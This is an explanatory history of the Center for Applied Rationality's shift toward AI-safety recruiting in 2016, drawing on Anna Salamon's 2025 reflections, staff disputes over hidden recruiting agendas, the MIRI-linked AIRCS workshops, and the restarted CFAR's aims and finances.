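Salamon also wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or to a lesser extent for other AI safety groups, or because they thought it would help in some other way. Effective altruists paid a significant part of the workshop fees, and they minded the $3,900 price less because they saw it as an expense of doing good.

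She was in a position to know, and the claim did not help her raise money from people who wanted a general CFAR. But it covers nine years, and CFAR received far more in grants after 2016 than it had raised in its first years, so a total for the whole period is weak evidence about the donors of 2013. Some of them had valued CFAR precisely because it was not committed to AI. The claim also simplifies the position of Open Philanthropy, which had named effective altruism rather than AI as its primary interest in the workshops.

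If she is broadly right, CFAR's 2016 announcement was somewhat at odds with what many of its donors wanted. Salamon had argued that AI safety did not mainly need more supporters, while many donors were apparently paying CFAR to find more researchers for MIRI. Recruiting a researcher who thinks well fits both aims, but a donor can more easily see that someone was hired than how well they think.

### How the AI aim affected participants

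Salamon's main complaint about the old workshops was that she and some other staff tried to change participants without being equally willing to learn from them. She tried to put AI aside for a few days and take an interest in the participants, but she was scared about AI risk "all the time" and was also there to make progress on it.

As a result, the participants she found most worth her attention or inviting back were mainly of two kinds. Some had the mathematical or computing skills for AI safety and thought "in MIRI-ish ways". Others might donate to CFAR or an effective altruist group, organise alumni, or spread the culture. She was too tired to care much about people who were good at making things or who did research in ways unfamiliar to CFAR, although they might have broadened its outlook. She thought she and other leaders had then passed these narrow tastes on to the alumni.

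Jacob Steinhardt had complained of much the same bias at MIRI in 2013, and the lawyer had predicted it for CFAR in 2016. Salamon's admission carries weight because she was describing her own attention, which nobody else could observe. But she was talking about the old CFAR in general, so she may have had these tastes well before December 2016.

She was also applying a stricter standard than the one she set in 2016, and an instructor could fail it while keeping every promise made that year. In 2025 she wanted staff to put effort into influencing someone only if they put equal effort into letting that person change them.

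#### Sabien's accusation

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, wrote under the September announcement that he had directly observed certain staff members who did not reliably put participants' interests first. He said they had various agendas, often undisclosed and not all about AI, and might put a participant's interests second, third or lower. He added that this did not seem to be a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants. Sabien advised people he cared about not to attend.

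Salamon disagreed, saying she had felt a duty of care throughout. When she had an agenda relevant to a conversation with a participant, such as AI safety recruiting, she said she had "generally shared it with them". She thought CFAR had made mistakes with the community it set up, not in its duties to individual participants.

Sabien spent about three years at CFAR, so he could have seen such things. But he said he was constrained in how specific he could be, so readers cannot check what he saw or decide whether they would have objected to it. Another commenter wrote that Sabien had been very unhappy as an employee, which may have affected his judgement or may have been a result of what he saw. Salamon was defending her own conduct while trying to fill a workshop. Their dispute matters for the 2016 decision because a hidden recruiting agenda would have broken one of the promises that came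 with it. Neither gave enough detail to show whether that happened.

A former colleague of Salamon's said more about AIRCS, where the interests of CFAR and the participants were most likely to diverge. This person said without embarrassment that the workshops were "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI" and recalled that the website had made this clear. Most or all participants had a technical interview before they came. They spent about a quarter of the workshop on circling, a kind of group conversation in which people tell one another what they are feeling. Staff could have deep personal talks with someone for several days and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, that the person wasn't good enough.

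The colleague found this "callous" at times, but thought the staff had discussed the problem and handled it well, and knew of no participant they had exploited or treated badly. Most participants had a good time whether or not MIRI hired them. The description of AIRCS is blunter than that of a staff member who told Arthur Milchior it was not entirely a recruiting programme. Both descriptions can be true if the organisers also hoped to teach people something.

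CFAR probably kept its 2016 promise about hidden purposes better at AIRCS than at the mainline workshops. Programmers who had sat through a technical interview for AIRCS could guess that someone was assessing them. Mainline participants, who had paid $3,900 to learn to think more clearly, had less reason to suspect that Salamon was noticing who might be useful for AI safety.

### What Salamon changed her mind about

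Salamon wrote that around 2020 she changed her mind about what kinds of organisation had any chance of making things better, and that she found the change hard to explain. In her shortest attempt, a footnote to CFAR's September post, she wrote that she had come to think certain methods of getting many people to back the same account of things were predictably useless in some ways, and that there had been too much of this in her work for CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI.

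In December she turned the lesson into a rule that CFAR should not ask anyone to make large sacrifices unless that person can tell from their own knowledge whether the effort is worth it. She explained part of her reasoning with chess. When you play moves that look good to you, your opponent will show you where your thinking was wrong. You may lose just as often with a friend's recommended moves, but you learn less because the mistakes weren't yours.

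Many staff at the old CFAR worked more than 60 hours a week and made other sacrifices for a distant benefit they could not observe. Participants sometimes tried strange mental habits on the instructors' authority, because it would "help with AI risk somehow". Salamon feared that such work could do harm on average, and that nobody would learn much from it if no individual had thought most of it was a good idea. She also worried that a cult leader could more easily exploit people who had got used to deferring in this way. She still thought the old workshops had probably been good for people overall.

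In 2016 Salamon had warned against recruits who merely copied conclusions about AI. By 2025 she thought CFAR itself had encouraged some of this copying. Her criticism was more of CFAR's conduct than of the reasoning behind the 2016 decision.

Others had reached a similar view. Owen Cotton-Barratt predicted in 2016 that an explicit AI safety aim would put people under pressure to accept the community's opinions. A commenter called Tsvi, probably the Tsvi Benson-Tilsen who joined MIRI after the 2015 summer course, wrote under the September post that CFAR had often been very helpful to him and others, but had also "not infrequently" damaged people's thinking, for reasons to do with groups. He thought that CFAR, and maybe Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to let newcomers help write the group's story about itself. Salamon agreed that this was hard to fix and said it was more or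 less why the restart had taken five years.

None of this shows that the 2016 announcement caused the trouble. Groups can put pressure on newcomers without an official cause, and LessWrong had many shared opinions before CFAR adopted a mission about AI. But the person who claimed that CFAR would improve collective epistemology later thought CFAR had harmed it in important ways, which weakens the original claim.

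Salamon also gave a new reason why CFAR had been hard to understand. In 2019 CFAR had blamed its name, among other things. She now recalled having claimed, more or less, that CFAR was running itself in the best or most rational way. When somebody publicly suggested a better way, she felt she had to change the plan, refute the critic, or keep such people from objecting next time, for instance "by withholding information about our workings". She feared that many of the staff would lose heart if even a small but vocal minority said they were doing it wrong. In December 2016 she had said that CFAR must become "intelligible", but an organisation in this state would have had trouble doing so, however carefully it wrote its mission statement.

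### What hindsight may have altered

Salamon has since written that CFAR was from its founding "more focused on rationality education for fairly small sets of people", such as those who might contribute to AI safety. CFAR said much the same in one of its answers in the 2019 question session. This fits the effort to reach high-impact people that CFAR described in January 2016, but not Michaud's appeal a month earlier for a large expansion of the workshops. That plan looks like a detour in hindsight, though CFAR presented it at the time as the future of the organisation.

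The 2025 post mostly treats 2012 to 2020 as a single period and gives December 2016 little prominence. This is reasonable as an account of Salamon's motives, which seem to have changed little, but less reliable as a history of CFAR's activities, because the large shift in workshop time towards AI came only in 2018. Someone who attended an ordinary workshop in 2013 would recognise less of their experience in her account than someone who attended AIRCS.

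She also credited the new CFAR with separating the premises it acts on from its beliefs about what is true, so that staff can work together without claiming that their plan is the best one possible. This was less new than she suggested, because her 2016 footnote on the words "we believe" had already left staff free to disagree with the mission. But people seem to have felt freer to disagree at the new CFAR. The footnote's permission would not have helped much if their leader panicked whenever an outsider doubted the mission.

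The main thing Salamon's 2025 account added to the 2016 explanation was fear. In her December 2016 posts, she argued calmly about where a small organisation could do most good and gave no date for dangerous AI, but in 2025 she remembered the period as an emergency. People often remember their past feelings as stronger or simpler than they were, especially once they regret what they did. But her memory has some support from the time, because Michaud told donors in 2015 that decisions over the coming months would shape the field of AI risk. If Salamon felt that kind of urgency, it helps to explain why she found it so hard to leave AI out of a general workshop, and why a partial focus no longer seemed enough.

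### CFAR's present aims

The restarted CFAR calls itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality to show that it does not claim to be the only one. Salamon, its executive director, wrote that it is "not backchained" from recruiting people to AI safety, persuading them to support better AI policy, or anything similar. She said her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety".

This reverses the central idea of 2016, when CFAR chose whom to train by working backwards from AI safety. But its purpose and method were already partly separate then. Salamon had said that CFAR should pursue rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk. CFAR, at least as an organisation, still pursues rationality for its own sake, but no longer for the sake of existential risk.

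CFAR now writes mainly for the "rationality geeks", one of the three groups it named in 2016, both on its current mission page and in Salamon's post. The post describes a community, guests included, who love to "geek out" about questions such as what deserves their attention and where their goals come from. AI researchers and effective altruists are welcome, but CFAR no longer says their work is the reason for the workshops.

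About two-thirds of the classes are old favourites. The rest are mostly about respecting parts of a person that a technique might override, which Salamon calls "honoring who-ness". All the instructors now work very part-time, so that nobody's income or sense of purpose depends on CFAR continuing. CFAR is considering bringing its co-founder Valentine Smith back to teach.

According to Salamon, Jack Carroll, an instructor, said that at the November 2025 workshop he liked the participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war". Carroll later explained in a comment that he had exaggerated, and had always liked participants in many ways. But he used to feel that he had to represent CFAR and its skills, and spent as much time as he could hiding outside class. This time he wasn't trying to sell anything. He also attributed some of the change to his social anxiety easing, and one workshop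 is a small sample.

Richard, a commenter who had attended a joint MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018, doubted that a new attitude would be enough. He wondered whether the name itself might hold CFAR back by leading its staff to treat the community as they had before 2020. In 2019 the staff had worried that the name was too general for an organisation so concerned with AI. The name now describes CFAR's work rather well, but Richard's concern was its history.

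With its new aims, CFAR can no longer make its old case for donations. Salamon said she was wary of gifts from effective altruists who wanted a proven way to turn money into lives saved, because CFAR was not offering one. At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and hoped to raise between $125,000 and $200,000. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR planned roughly four more for 2026, starting in Austin in January, and expected to lose about $130,600 on workshops that year if they went as November's had.

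Salamon did not yet know whether CFAR could cover its costs this way. If it could not, she planned to close it rather than go back to raising money for what it might do about AI.
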